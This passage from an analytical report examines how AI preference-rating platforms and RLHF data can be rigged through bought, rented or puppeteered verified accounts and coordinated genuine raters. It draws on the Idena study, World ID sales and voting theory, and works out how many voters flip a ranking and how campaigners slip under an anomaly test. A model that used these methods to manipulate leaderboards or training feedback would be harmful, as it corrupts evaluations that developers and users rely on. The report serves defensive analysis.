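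A face match doesn't prevent duplicate accounts either. If Ana has two passports, her face matches both photos. To detect this, the app would have to compare her face with every face already registered, which would bring back the large database and the error rates of the iris scan.

### Passport or iris?

| | Passport check | World's Orb |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Holders of supported documents; Self accepts passports from more than 60 countries | Nearly 18 million people verified by April 2026 |
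| Cost to the user | About a minute with a phone, for someone who already has a passport | A trip to an Orb |
| Whom to trust | Every accepted state, the app and whoever runs its register | The Orbs and their operators |
| Main weakness in uniqueness | A second document | A missed match between two scans of the same eyes |

Far more people today have passports than Orb credentials. Most of the world's population has no passport, and Proof of Passport's developers say about half of people in the United States have one. But even if only one in ten of the 477,322 users in the Chatbot Arena records had a supported passport, almost 48,000 could take part, compared with about a thousand if they held Orb credentials at the worldwide rate. Passport apps still don't support every country's documents. On ZKPassport's feedback page, a user from Bolivia reported trying for about half an hour before learning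 that the app did not accept Bolivian documents.

The passport check's one advantage in enforcing uniqueness is that it looks for an exact match between codes, so it will not confuse two strangers however many people register. World's matching can confuse them, and the risk grows with the database. But a dual national can get two accounts by scanning both passports, while a cheat trying to pass the Orb twice has to hope for a matching error or cause one. As with credentials from several issuers, the extra accounts matter most in a small dataset. There the Orb's limit is stricter in principle, though nobody has confirmed its error rates at scale.

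Trust is harder to compare, because World depends on one company's hardware, while a passport check depends on the least reliable state whose documents the platform accepts. The software can also have flaws. In its second audit of Self, zkSecurity found a flaw in a shared library that let an attacker fake a proof that any chosen certificate was on Self's list. In principle, someone could have used certificates that no state had issued. Self had already fixed this flaw in its own code. Another flaw let users choose weaker rules than the platform intended and skip its checks on age or nationality. Self was working on a fix at the time.

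In the version that zkSecurity audited in January 2025, the owner of Self's register could add a person without any proof, or change the record of whether a passport had been used. These functions were for testing, maintenance and emergencies. According to Celo, Self's servers now check the proof by default and send the platform a signed result, so a platform that uses this mode has to trust that result.

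Projects have mostly promoted these checks for cryptocurrency giveaways, account recovery and voting. One of Proof of Passport's developers mentions FreedomTool, a team working on a system for shadow elections, but gives no number of voters. Shadow elections are unofficial votes held alongside or instead of a state's own. The voting platform in the ZKPassport thread was still experimental. No AI developer, arena or survey company is publicly known to use a zero-knowledge passport check to admit raters or respondents, so there are no figures on how many people would complete one or how many duplicates it would catch.

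## Who controls a verified account

Even if an issuer never enrols the same person twice, someone else may control an account a day after enrolment, and the issuer and the rating platform may both fail to notice.

### Sale, rental and puppeteering

In a sale, the person who enrolled permanently hands over the account for a single payment. In a rental, they let someone else use it for a while, usually for regular payments, and can take it back. In puppeteering, one operator runs the accounts of many people who enrolled genuinely. The operator often recruits them for this purpose and pays them to come back whenever the issuer requires new proof that they exist.

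Enrolment checks don't catch this, because a real person honestly enrolled each account. In the earlier example, Ana, Ben and Chloe each enrolled once, with the secrets 5, 11 and 19. Suppose Ben now pays the other two for their secrets. His phone can then compute all three arena nullifiers (28 for Ana, 36 for Ben and 12 for Chloe) and produce a valid proof for each. The arena correctly counts three people, but Ben casts all their votes. This works whether the issuer scanned three pairs of eyes or read three genuine passports.

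### Idena's puzzles and its stake

The most detailed evidence of how far puppeteering can go comes from Idena, the blockchain project that tested its members with puzzles. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) follows the project from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and he and Berman hold its tokens, which gave them a financial interest in its reputation, but most of the findings are unflattering to it. Ohlhaver holds no tokens and received no payment for the paper.

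Idena held a test every one to three weeks, and all members took it at the same time. Each member had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed the same pictures in two orders, and the member had to pick the one that told a story. Reaching full "human" status took four tests. Bots did not succeed in creating accounts during the period studied. Anecdotes suggest that a very quick person might manage two accounts, or very rarely three.

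Members earned tokens for passing the test and for running a node, a computer that helps check the network's transactions. Ohlhaver and colleagues mostly give the rewards as $2 to $14 per account per round, but over the whole period the rewards ranged from $1.60 to $98, with a median of $14.

To deter sales, Idena locked a fifth of these earnings in the account as a stake, and withdrawing the stake destroyed the account's verified status. Suppose an account holds a stake of $50 and a buyer pays $30 for its private key, the secret code that controls it. The seller can keep a copy of the key, withdraw the $50 and leave the buyer with nothing. A buyer who expects this won't pay. The buyer would also have to pass the next test for the purchased account at the same time as taking it for their own account.

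Ohlhaver and colleagues say that these measures did undermine account sales. Operators found that they could hire people instead.

### From a few odd payments to a network of pools

As Idena grew, its public transaction record showed groups of accounts sending their rewards to the same wallet at the same time. The money went on to cryptocurrency exchanges and did not come back. Modified versions of Idena's software also appeared that let people solve the puzzles without seeing their private key. In December 2020, a Russian operator told the Idena team about running a "human pool" of more than 500 people, who took the tests for payment in local currency or found others to do so.

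The business was profitable because rewards were the same everywhere while wages varied by country. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate a median wage of $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia. A reward of $14 for about 15 minutes of work comes to $56 an hour, so an operator could pay the local wage and keep nearly all of the reward. Even the lowest reward, $1.60, came to $6.40 an hour.

Idena put warnings on the puzzle screens to alert people whose accounts someone else was running, but these had little effect. In March 2021 it tried to make the pools visible by letting members delegate their accounts to a pool, whose operator ran a single node for all of them without needing their keys. The operator decided how to share most of the rewards and could close accounts and take their stakes. In return, the whole pool got only one vote on changes to Idena's rules.

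This made the pools visible but also cheaper to run. Ohlhaver and colleagues describe a pool's profit per round as follows:

before: profit = a × (c + m − t − n)

after: profit = a × (c + m − t) − n

Here a is the number of accounts, c the reward for passing the test, m the reward for running a node, t the cost of a person's time and n the cost of a node. *IIP-5* (midenaio, 2022), a proposal to change Idena's rules, put the rent for a suitable server at about $7 to $10 a month. At $8, an operator with 100 accounts would have saved $792 a month by running one node instead of 100.

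Between June 2021 and May 2022, the share of accounts that belonged to no pool fell from 62 to 27 per cent, while the share in pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22 to 61 per cent.

### How the study identified common control

Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts. They looked for accounts that joined or closed at the same moment or one right after another, which suggests that a single operator held all their keys. They also traced payments. In a suspicious pool, the operator kept the rewards, received the stakes when accounts closed, and collected tokens that members had earned before joining. All 31 pools showed signs of shared keys, though two fitted the payment pattern only partly. The researchers counted pools that sent money to one another as one entity, which reduced the 31 pools to 23 entities.

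| Group in May 2022 | Share of accounts | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts in no pool | 27% | 18% |
| All pools with more than 15 accounts | 61% | 70% |
| The 23 entities | At least about 40% | About 48% |
| The three largest of the 23 | About 19% | About 24% |

The 23 entities made up less than 0.6 per cent of the entities in the network. They controlled about 6,000 of Idena's roughly 15,000 accounts at the time, or 260 each on average. The three largest together controlled about 2,850, more than the 2,060 that lifted a model from fifth place to first in the earlier ranking example.

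Shared keys alone do not prove puppeteering. A family might give one relative all its keys and split the proceeds, and the transactions would look the same. Ohlhaver and colleagues distinguish cooperative pools from puppeteering by what members know and whether they can hold the operator accountable. Members of a pool understand the arrangement and can object if the operator cheats. Puppets either never learn that their account has a key or don't understand what the key is for.

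Some of the evidence for puppeteering in the large pools is direct. Two operators, who together controlled about 14 per cent of the network's accounts, confirmed that they paid people to take the tests. A video from an Egyptian pool showed children taking the tests, though it is unclear whether anyone paid them or whether they thought it was a game. That pool may also have included adults who had agreed to take part.

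The remaining evidence is circumstantial. Thousands of people had apparently trusted strangers with their earnings, yet Ohlhaver and colleagues found no advertisements for such a service, no lawsuits and no complaints from members on Idena's forums. The only complaints they found came from operators who said members had run off with "their" money. They acknowledge that an absence of evidence does not prove puppeteering, but they consider it the most plausible explanation for at least 40 per cent of accounts. They suspect the true share is higher, because they did not examine 84 smaller pools that held another 21.5 per cent.

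For a rating platform, it matters less whether the members were puppets. If 260 people willingly gave their keys to a trusted friend, the friend would still cast 260 votes. The evidence of shared keys, the stronger part of the study, is therefore enough to show a failure of control. But the 40 per cent figure does not apply directly to a public arena, because arenas do not pay their voters. A paid labelling platform is a closer comparison, since an operator can also collect money there for each additional account.

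### What Idena changed

Because each pool had only one vote, accounts outside the pools held about 89 per cent of the voting power and could pass a reform. Under *IIP-4* (midenaio, 2022), Idena began to pay members for locking up more of their own tokens, though larger stakes brought no extra votes. The reward depended on the stake raised to the power of 0.9, so it grew more slowly than the stake. In one worked example, a stake of 100 tokens earned 3.4 per cent per round and a stake of 100,000 earned 1.68 per cent.

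The reform was meant to make each account more valuable to its holder and riskier to buy. In July 2022, IIP-5 extended the formula to the rewards for running nodes. Only about 40 nodes then represented about 8,000 accounts. In a simulation with data from one round, people who ran their own node without a pool earned about 110,000 tokens in total instead of 28,000, while the operators of pools with more than 50 accounts earned about 164,000 instead of 241,000. This shift depended on large pools continuing to lock up, or stake, little money. Idena's *IIP-7* states that they did not stake.

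An operator with money to lock up could still profit from having many accounts. With an exponent of 0.9, a stake of 10,000 tokens in one account has a weight of 3,981, but the same tokens split evenly across 100 accounts have a combined weight of about 6,310, or 58 per cent more. midenaio considered this an advantage because it would encourage pools to put a stake in every account.

In October 2022, a change proposed in *IIP-8* (Zen, 2022) let members switch pools without the previous waiting period. This made it easier to leave an operator, at least for members who had their own keys.

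Two of the three largest networks shut down after the reforms began. One ended after the July change, and the Indonesian network closed after two later changes, sending its stakes to an exchange. The reforms may have driven them out, but the token's price had also been falling, which made every pool less profitable. Ohlhaver and colleagues leave the effects of the reforms to a later essay. Idena was still using this kind of staking in March 2025, according to a grant application on Gitcoin (*IDENA*, 2025). The project describes its identities as "puppet-resistant" in its profile on Karma, a site for grant-funded projects, but this description is not a measurement.

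### The trade in World IDs

Puppeteers appeared on Idena after it had made account sales difficult. World's known problem in 2023 was the simpler one of people selling their accounts. That May, the Chinese news site BlockBeats reported that people in China, where World was not yet enrolling anyone, were buying iris scans from Cambodia and Africa for as little as $30. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* notes that BlockBeats did not establish whether the scans were genuine or whether anyone had used them successfully.

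World's own statement is better evidence. In The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023), a spokesperson confirmed "a few hundred instances" in which someone was given an incentive to enrol and their World ID then went to another person's app. The company told Gizmodo that people were passing on World IDs, not iris scans. A buyer could vote in an arena with a World ID in their app, but not with an iris scan alone.

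More than 1.7 million people had signed up by then, so 300 cases would have been about one in 5,700. That count includes only the sales World had noticed, and an account that someone enrols normally and hands over a month later might show no sign of a sale at enrolment. The company did not confirm the $30 price, which the earlier cost examples also used. It comes from the BlockBeats report and from allegations that Ohlhaver and colleagues cite.

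World responded by changing the in-person sign-up and replacing static QR codes with ones that change. The Orb presumably reads the code to determine which app should receive the World ID, so a changing code would make it harder to use a picture that a buyer had sent in advance. People could still enroll with their own phone and sell the account afterwards. World acknowledged that its precautions did not fully prevent collusion or other ways around the limit of one proof per person.

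In April 2026, ZachXBT, a pseudonymous cryptocurrency investigator, wrote on X that World had created a black market for verified accounts. *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water* (Basu, 2026) and EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project* report the accusation, and CoinGape describes a screenshot of accounts offered for as little as $0.50. All three reports are based on ZachXBT's post, so they count as one source.

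A screenshot of an offer shows an asking price, but not that anyone bought an account or that the accounts worked. It is also unclear whether the accounts had passed the Orb check or only one of World's weaker checks. The price would matter a great deal to an arena, because the 2,060 accounts in the ranking example would cost only $1,030 at $0.50 each.

### Accounts on paid labelling platforms

A verified account on a labelling platform gives access to paid work, which is probably why AlgorithmWatch found a black market in European accounts. Location adds to an account's value because when a labelling company excludes a country, as Scale AI did, people there may need someone else's account to work for it.

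A worker who buys a verified account can quickly earn back its price. If an account cost $30 and the work paid a hypothetical $10 an hour, this would take three hours. A worker who rents an account could give the owner half the wages and still earn more than in many local jobs. A price high enough to deter someone who wants to rig a public ranking might therefore not deter someone who wants the work.

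Someone who buys a single account may rate as carefully as the person whose name is on it. The developer may still draw false conclusions, for example by taking the ratings for the views of people in Germany when the buyer has never lived there.

### Testing the remedies

Most proposed remedies try to bring back the person who enrolled or give that person a reason not to part with the account.

| Remedy | Sale | Rental | Paid person who turns up when asked |
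|---|---|---|---|
| Face re-check | Stops it if the seller is gone and the check works | Stops it only when the owner is unavailable | Does not stop it |
| Expiry | Ends it at the next renewal | Does not stop it if the owner renews | Does not stop it |
| Recovery by the original holder | Makes it risky for the buyer | Has little effect while the owner is content with the payments | Does not stop it |
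| Locked stake | Makes it risky for the buyer | Deters owners only if they have to share the key | Does not stop it if the operator holds the key |

#### Face re-checks

In its whitepaper, World proposed a face check on the user's phone so that only the person who enrolled could use the World ID. As Ohlhaver and colleagues note, World also admitted in the whitepaper that nobody can be sure the phone is running the right code or that the camera image is genuine. Value the Markets' *World ID Upgrade Strengthens Biometric Identity Verification for Consumers and AI Agents* describes a newer feature called "human continuity", which checks that the same person is present across several sessions.

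The effect of a face check depends on its timing. If an arena checks the rater only at login, a renter can have the owner look into the camera once and then vote all day. If it checks at random, on average once every 50 votes, a renter who casts 100 votes will need the owner about twice, at unpredictable times. This would be awkward if the owner lived several time zones away, but not for a puppeteer with a room full of paid owners. If the arena checked at every vote, each owner would have to stay at the screen. The owners could then cast the votes themselves, but the puppeteer could tell them which answer to choose, so the votes would still not be independent.

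#### Expiry

If credentials expire, as Adler and colleagues recommend, a buyer loses the account unless the seller helps to renew it. If sellers charged $30 a year for this, an attacker would have to pay for the accounts every year. That might discourage someone who wants to influence a model's training over a long period. But a campaign to push a new model up a ranking could be over within weeks, before a yearly credential expires.

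More frequent checks burden honest raters more and still do not stop paid ones. Idena required its members to prove themselves at a fixed time every one to three weeks, and its puppets kept attending. Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that once account trading becomes difficult, puppeteering is the next best strategy for a cheat. One case cannot establish a general rule, but it shows that frequent checks are not enough when each pass earns more than it costs to pay a person for their time.

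#### Recovery by the original holder

In March 2023, according to The Block, World said that users could reclaim their World ID with a second Orb scan, which would help deter people from selling their IDs. As far as Ohlhaver and colleagues knew, the company had not introduced this feature by December 2023.

Buyers risk losing an account if the seller recovers it. If four in ten sellers took their accounts back before the buyer could use them, a price of $30 would amount to $50 per usable account. But many sellers may not know that they can reclaim an account, or may live far from an Orb. Revocable keys, as in World ID 4.0, could even make renting safer for owners, who could give a renter temporary access and cancel it if the payments stopped.

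Like renewal, recovery can lead to a second account if it changes the nullifier. The buyer might then keep the old account while the owner sells the new one. To prevent this, either recovery has to leave the nullifier unchanged, or the arena needs a way to identify the old accounts to close without identifying their owners.

#### Locked stakes

A stake works best against a sale between strangers, because either of them can take the money. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, proposed a similar deposit for online voting in 2019. Anyone who obtained a voter's key could steal the deposit, which would discourage voters from sharing their keys. But the deposit does not deter a puppeteer who has held the key from the start if the verified person does not know the key exists.

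A labelling company could build up a stake for each rater by holding back part of their wages, as Idena did with its rewards. An arena doesn't pay its voters, so it would have to ask them for a deposit. If it asked for $20, most people who cast only three or four votes would probably leave.

Cryptographers have proposed another check, a proof of complete knowledge, which shows that someone has unrestricted use of a key. This rules out arrangements where special hardware lets the key sign only the votes a briber has paid for. Ohlhaver and colleagues point out that it does not show whether that user is the person who enrolled. A puppeteer with full access to 500 keys could therefore pass the check 500 times.

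### Putting a price on forgery

Even if no remedy rules out every transfer, a platform can ask what an account costs an attacker. This amount, the price of forgery, corresponds to the cost per account in Huang and colleagues' attack formula. *The Price of Forgery* (Porobov, 2026) applies it to fake accounts, bribed users and hired helpers alike, because a platform can ask what attackers paid for their accounts without knowing how they got them.

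Porobov also proposes a protocol called Upala to measure the price of forgery. An organisation puts money into a pool and offers to pay everyone who has passed a particular identity check to permanently destroy that verified identity. The offer starts low and rises in steps. When the number of people accepting it passes a set threshold, the organisation records the current offer as the price of forgery, then lowers the offer and starts again.

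The size of the pool affects the result, because an attacker has fixed costs to recover. In Porobov's formula,

price of forgery = cost per account + (fixed costs + profit) / n

where n is the number of accounts the attacker can cash in, which is the pool divided by the offer. Suppose each account costs the attacker $10, and fixed costs and the desired profit come to $6,000. With a pool of $8,000, the attack pays once the offer reaches $40, because the attacker can then cash in 200 accounts and each must cover $30 of the $6,000. With a pool of $20,000, it pays at about $14. If the pool holds less than $6,000, this attacker will never appear, however high the offer. The same identity check can therefore seem almost three times as secure in a small test as in a larger one. Porobov recognises the problem and suggests raising the pool in steps as well.

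A reliable price would help an arena choose its voting cap. In the earlier example, a $30 credential could not protect a first place worth $100,000, because each account was worth about $49 with a cap of 100 interactions. With a cap of 50, the company would need 4,120 accounts worth about $24 each, and the attack would lose money.

Porobov compares the payments to bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report security flaws. Paying bot operators buys information about a weakness, and the organisation can lose no more than it put into the pool. However, Porobov is the protocol's author and reports no measurements. Porobov cites Ohlhaver and colleagues for the claim that an Idena operator could obtain a validated account for roughly $20 a month, but their study contains no such price.

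The auction may also fail to measure the cost of a fake identity, because genuine users can take the money too. At the Indonesian median wage, $5 is about seven hours' pay. If a few hundred genuine users accepted the offer, the organisation might mistake them for a bot army. The result would still show how cheaply people give up their accounts, which matters to a platform worried about account sales.

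Rentals are harder to price this way because a participant in the auction has to destroy the identity, while someone rigging a ranking might need it for only a week. If owners want $30 to give up an account permanently but $3 to lend it for a week, the auction will overstate the cost of the attack tenfold. An attacker with better uses for a stock of accounts may not enter them in the auction, so low participation does not prove that a check is secure.

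Porobov suggests that the price of forgery for an account that has passed three independent checks is roughly the sum of the prices for each check. This makes sense if the attacker has to defeat each check separately. But a puppeteer who has already recruited someone with a passport can pay the same person a little more to visit an Orb and solve a few puzzles. If a recruit costs $30 for one check and $5 for each further one, an account that has passed all three costs $40 rather than the $90 you would get by adding three separate prices.

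## Coordination among genuine people

A campaign can steer ratings without taking over any accounts. A company may ask its staff to vote for its model, an agency may pay a few hundred people to press thumbs-up, or an online group may urge its members to pick whichever answer supports its cause. A different person owns and personally operates each account, so the accounts would pass even a perfect iris scan and a face check at every vote. They fail the independence condition, and paid voters' accounts usually fail the own-judgement condition too.

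### How many raters it takes

Suppose 1,000 verified raters each vote once between answers A and B. Of these, k have agreed to vote for B, and the others split 52 to 48 in favour of A. B wins if

k + 0.48 × (1,000 − k) > 0.52 × (1,000 − k)

This simplifies to k > 40/1.04, or about 38.5, so 39 coordinated raters are enough. The other 961 give A an average of 499.7 votes and B 461.3, and the 39 lift B to 500.3. If the others split 70 to 30, the campaign needs 286 raters. In general, if A's lead among the other raters is m, written as a fraction, the campaign needs a share of m/(1 + m) of all raters. That is 3.8 per cent of the pool for a lead of 4 points and 28.6 per cent for a lead of 40 points.

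The same numbers apply to a buyer who pays raters at random, because some of the money goes to people who would have voted for B anyway. A buyer who can identify A's supporters needs to pay fewer people. If all 1,000 raters would honestly have split 520 to 480 for A, paying 21 of A's supporters to switch makes it 499 to 501, since each switch takes a vote from A and gives one to B. Someone adding fake accounts would need 41. Against a 700 to 300 majority, the buyer would need 201 people, while someone adding fake accounts would need 401. A personhood check blocks the fake accounts but not the bribes, even though bribing A's supporters takes only about half as many identities.

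Paying a genuine person for a vote may also cost much less than buying their account. Someone who sells a World ID gives up future use of it, but selling a vote takes only a minute and lets the seller keep the ID.

A campaign can affect training without winning a majority, because the reward model learns from the size of the lead. If A has a 70% to 30% majority, 39 coordinated raters on the other side leave it well ahead but reduce the gap in Bradley-Terry scores from 0.85 to 0.72.

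Raters who can choose their own prompts have more power. Suppose each of the 1,000 may make 50 comparisons. Ordinary raters ask about a product once and favour answer A 70 to 30, while campaigners use all 50 comparisons on that product and always choose B. Eight campaigners among the 1,000 are then enough to put B ahead. The cap of 50 comparisons per person does not prevent this, but a cap on each person's comparisons per topic would.

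### Puppets and colluders

Ohlhaver and colleagues, who documented the puppeteering on Idena, argue that this kind of coordination is not separate from the problem of Sybil attacks. They distinguish two meanings of Sybil resistance. The first is filtering humans from bots, which Idena achieved. The second is filtering out humans who act like bots, which they claim is the same problem as preventing collusion.

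1. The point of one account per human is to spread influence evenly, which works only if each human controls their own account.
2. Control depends on what leads a person to a decision. Someone who passes every test and then votes as a paymaster wishes is in control only on paper.
3. People do not form beliefs and desires alone. Their views correlate with those of the people they talk to and trade with.
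4. A puppet is an extreme case of this. The puppet's choices follow those of one other party, who has more information, money or status.
5. Colluders correlate with one another and hold the same kind of advantage over everyone else. The people they steer are the puppets.
6. Since each side of the relationship implies the other, nobody can solve one problem without solving the other.

The argument is persuasive when a platform has only votes to examine, because 39 puppets, 39 paid voters and 39 loyal employees can leave identical records. It is less convincing about remedies, because a way to reclaim a stolen key would help a puppet who wants to leave but make no difference to an employee who wants her company to win.

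The weakest step is from the third premise to the fourth, because views can correlate for reasons unrelated to anyone's power. If 700 raters notice the same arithmetic mistake in an answer, their votes agree because the answer is wrong. Developers pay to find this kind of agreement, so a platform that treated correlation itself as a fault would throw away its best data.

Ohlhaver and colleagues warn that trying to stamp out collusion by making everyone equally informed would lead to surveillance. They prefer to limit what a group can gain from acting together. They also concede that whether a group seems cooperative or collusive depends partly on whether its aims suit the observer, and that the same person can be a colluder in one setting and a puppet in another.

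One reply is that sincere agreement is legitimate even when people have organised it, and that discounting their votes would penalise them for talking to one another. For example, members of a patients' association may all prefer answers that mention side effects because they have learned from one another what happens when a doctor doesn't mention them.

A second reply is that a personhood check makes a campaign harder to organise, even if it cannot stop one. Someone who could otherwise open 39 accounts in an afternoon without telling anyone has to find 39 people, persuade or pay them, and trust them all to keep quiet. Idena's operators could pay their recruits out of the rewards, but in an unpaid arena whoever wants the votes has to fund the campaign.

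### Telling a campaign from a shared opinion

Raters may vote the same way because they share an opinion or because they are part of a campaign. A vote is independent if the rater would have cast it without being instructed or paid to. Platforms cannot observe this directly, and the indirect signs are ambiguous.

Timing is one sign of coordination. A burst of votes for a model within an hour of a post in a company's chat channel looks suspicious, but a popular video about the model could cause the same burst. Payments are better evidence, but an arena cannot trace them the way researchers could on Idena's public ledger.

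A platform could also test whether raters favour a particular model or the qualities of its answers. Someone who sincerely likes a model's answers should like similar answers from other models, while someone under orders to promote the model needs to recognise it. If the platform occasionally had another program reword both answers, loyal employees would no longer recognise their model. But rewording would also remove the style that other people sincerely like, so their votes would change too. And if raters were told to favour certain content, such as any answer that recommends a particular brand, they could still do so after the rewording.

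Regulating conduct may be more practical than inferring motives. Many countries' election laws let anyone campaign but forbid paying for votes. A rating platform could likewise allow persuasion but ban payments and instructions from employers. It would have to rely mostly on leaks to enforce the ban, and leaks become more likely as more people take part.

### How little a rule can do about false names

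Voting theory can help judge how much a platform gains from limiting each person to one account, because it covers what the platform could do without that limit. In *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) call a rule false-name-proof if nobody ever benefits from using more than one identity. Majority rule is not false-name-proof. If one person prefers A and two prefer B, A's supporter can open two more accounts and win 3 to 2.

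Choosing between options A and B with a coin flip that ignores the votes removes any benefit from extra accounts, but also any reason to vote. The unanimity rule is slightly better. An option wins if it gets every vote, and otherwise a coin flip decides. A supporter of A gains nothing from a second account. If nobody has voted for B, one vote for A is enough. If everyone else has voted for B, one vote for A forces the coin flip and another adds nothing. If both options already have votes, the coin flip happens anyway. But A has only an even chance of winning even if it gets 100 votes and B gets one.

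Conitzer (2007) proved in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* that hardly anything better exists. The proof covers rules that treat all options alike and under which no voter does better by not voting. Every false-name-proof rule of this type picks an option at random with some fixed probability, and otherwise draws two options at random and applies the unanimity rule to them. In a contest among 129 models, the number in the Chatbot Arena simulation, any one model would be in the drawn pair 2 times in 129. A model that every voter ranked first would therefore win at most 1.6 per cent of the time.

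Conitzer's definition covers a cheat who casts several different votes. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, ask only for immunity to exact copies, as when someone reloads a web page and clicks the same option again. Even this is too strong a requirement for rules that involve no chance. Suppose Ana adds a copy of her own vote. The outcome must not become better for her, or she would gain by copying, and it must not become worse, or a genuine second voter with her tastes would do better to abstain. If she is never indifferent between two outcomes, the outcome has to stay the same. Copies can therefore be removed one by one without changing the outcome, so 700 votes for A and 300 for B must lead to the same result as one vote for each. Bonifacio and Fioravanti also prove that such a rule must treat all voters alike. If it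 treats the options alike too, it cannot choose a winner from one vote each without using chance.

A rule that is safe against free extra accounts can depend on which opinions exist, but not on how many people hold them. Preference data is meant to measure how many people hold each opinion, so some limit on accounts is necessary.

### What it changes if extra votes cost something

The limit need not be perfect. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, assume that a person's first vote is free and that each further vote costs c, measured as a fraction of what winning is worth to that person. If a verified account costs $30 and the win is worth $3,000, c is 0.01. When both options have some votes and A is ahead, the best false-name-proof rule is

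P(A wins) = min(1, 1/2 + c × (votes for A − votes for B))

An extra vote raises the chance of winning by at most c, so it is never worth its price. With c at 0.01, A has a 90 per cent chance of winning with a 520 to 480 lead and is certain to win with a 700 to 300 lead. As the number of voters grows, near-ties become rarer and the majority's choice becomes almost certain to win. But if the win is worth $100,000, c falls to 0.0003, and A's chances with those same leads drop to 51 and 62 per cent.

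Although arenas are unlikely to settle their rankings by lottery, the formula shows how far a platform can rely on a vote count when accounts have a given price. It also supports the view that an imperfect check is better than none. In *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, Conitzer (2007) finds that a platform may not have to check everyone. It can check whether the votes in chosen groups came from different people, and discard some if they did not. Under the right conditions, the risk of a check is enough to remove the incentive for a second account. *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* also assumes that a designer can limit false names but not eliminate them, and looks for statistical ways to judge whether the result is still correct.

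Wagman and Conitzer also consider supporters who share the cost of extra votes. If 480 people who prefer B split the price of one more account, each pays 1/480 of it, but all benefit from B's better chance of winning. A rule that removes this incentive must respond much more weakly to the vote count than one that deters only people acting alone. With c at 0.01, the best coalition-proof rule gives A a 50.1 per cent chance of winning when the votes are 520 to 480 and a 50.8 per cent chance when they are 700 to 300. Even with c at 0.1, if between a third and two thirds of a very large electorate prefers A, the rule picks the minority's choice at least 40 per cent of the time.

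This result concerns genuine people who pool money to buy additional votes. If a personhood check makes additional votes impossible, majority rule between two options becomes safe again. Conitzer and Yokoo note that no coalition can then gain by voting against its members' preferences. A campaign among people who already prefer B only raises turnout.

The guarantee holds only if nobody outside the coalition pays its members. A rater who slightly prefers A may vote for B if paid $5. The guarantee also covers only two options. With three or more, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that a voting rule will sometimes reward an insincere vote if it involves no chance, lets every option win under some votes and does not always follow one voter's choice. Min and colleagues' attack on Chatbot Arena relied on insincere votes against the target model's rivals, cast whether or not the rivals'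 answers were better. One verified person can do the same on a small scale.

### Making honest ratings the best strategy

The same problem arises in training a model, which is more complicated than picking a winner, and Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study it in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their model, each of k raters values an answer by a weighted sum of known features, such as brevity or politeness, and labels a fixed set of n comparisons. A strategic rater labels them as if their weights were different. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can do better by labelling this way than by labelling honestly, whatever the other raters do.

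They prove that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences, Pessimistic Social Welfare and MaxMin-RLHF, do not meet this standard. Under the first, a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, this rater disagrees strongly with everyone else and gains influence by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody cares about.

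In the worst case, however much data is collected, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the average benefit that the best possible model would give the k raters. With 1,000 raters, that is 0.1 per cent. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and uses a theorem of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite type, which leaves only two possibilities. The method either always follows the same rater, which is terrible if the other 999 want the opposite, or always chooses between the same two responses, which is terrible if both are useless.

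Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for a method that is approximately strategyproof. It estimates each rater's weights, with a margin of error, from that rater's own choices, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then picks the model that does best under the least favourable weights within the margins. A median is hard to shift by exaggeration. If five raters give brevity weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the average is 4 and the median is 3. If the last rater claims 100 instead, the average rises to 22 but the median stays at 3.

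With d features, what a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so halving the temptation takes four times as many comparisons per rater. The bound on the loss of quality has two parts, which grow roughly as

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

The first part falls as more raters join, but the second rises unless each rater also does more work. With 1,000 raters and 10 features, and ignoring constants and differences in how well each rater's comparisons cover the possible models, each rater would need to make 10 million comparisons to bring the second part down to 1. This is an upper bound, and the method may do much better in practice. Still, 10 million comparisons per rater is far from a setting where visitors cast 3.5 votes each. The guarantees also require the model to be able to vary each feature independently, which real answers rarely allow.

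More importantly for campaigns, the definition covers only a rater who deviates alone. A median offers some protection against groups, but less as the group grows. If 39 of 1,000 raters report an extreme weight, the median moves from the honest raters' 50th percentile to about their 52nd. If 286 do, it moves to about the 70th. Without a personhood check, a single person could submit all 286 reports.

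*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) traces part of the problem to how strongly raters can express their preferences. If raters can change only which answer they favour, and not how consistently they favour it, RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule that decides each issue separately. This is an idealised limit, because real raters do vary in how consistently they choose.

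### Looking for unusual voters

Platforms can also try to find the coordinated accounts or reduce their effect. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues tested one defence offline on public preference data from Chatbot Arena. The others discussed below come from different kinds of voting.

The test compares an account's votes with those of ordinary users. The platform uses past records to estimate how likely an ordinary user is to vote for each model. It multiplies the probabilities of all the account's votes to get the likelihood of that voting history. Then it uses the same estimates to generate many random voting histories. If no more than about 1 per cent of them are at least as unlikely as the account's, the platform flags the account.

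If ordinary users prefer a model in 40 per cent of its battles, an account that votes for it five times out of five has a likelihood of 0.4^5, or 1.02 per cent, and narrowly escapes detection. A sixth vote for the model lowers the figure to 0.41 per cent and exposes the account. One attacker with thousands of votes would be easy to spot, but 39 recruits with five votes each would all pass. Their 195 votes could not plausibly be chance if the platform combined them, but it would have to know which accounts to combine. Selecting everyone who chose the model five times out of five would also catch honest users, because among 100,000 who each voted in five of its battles, about 1,000 would do so by chance.

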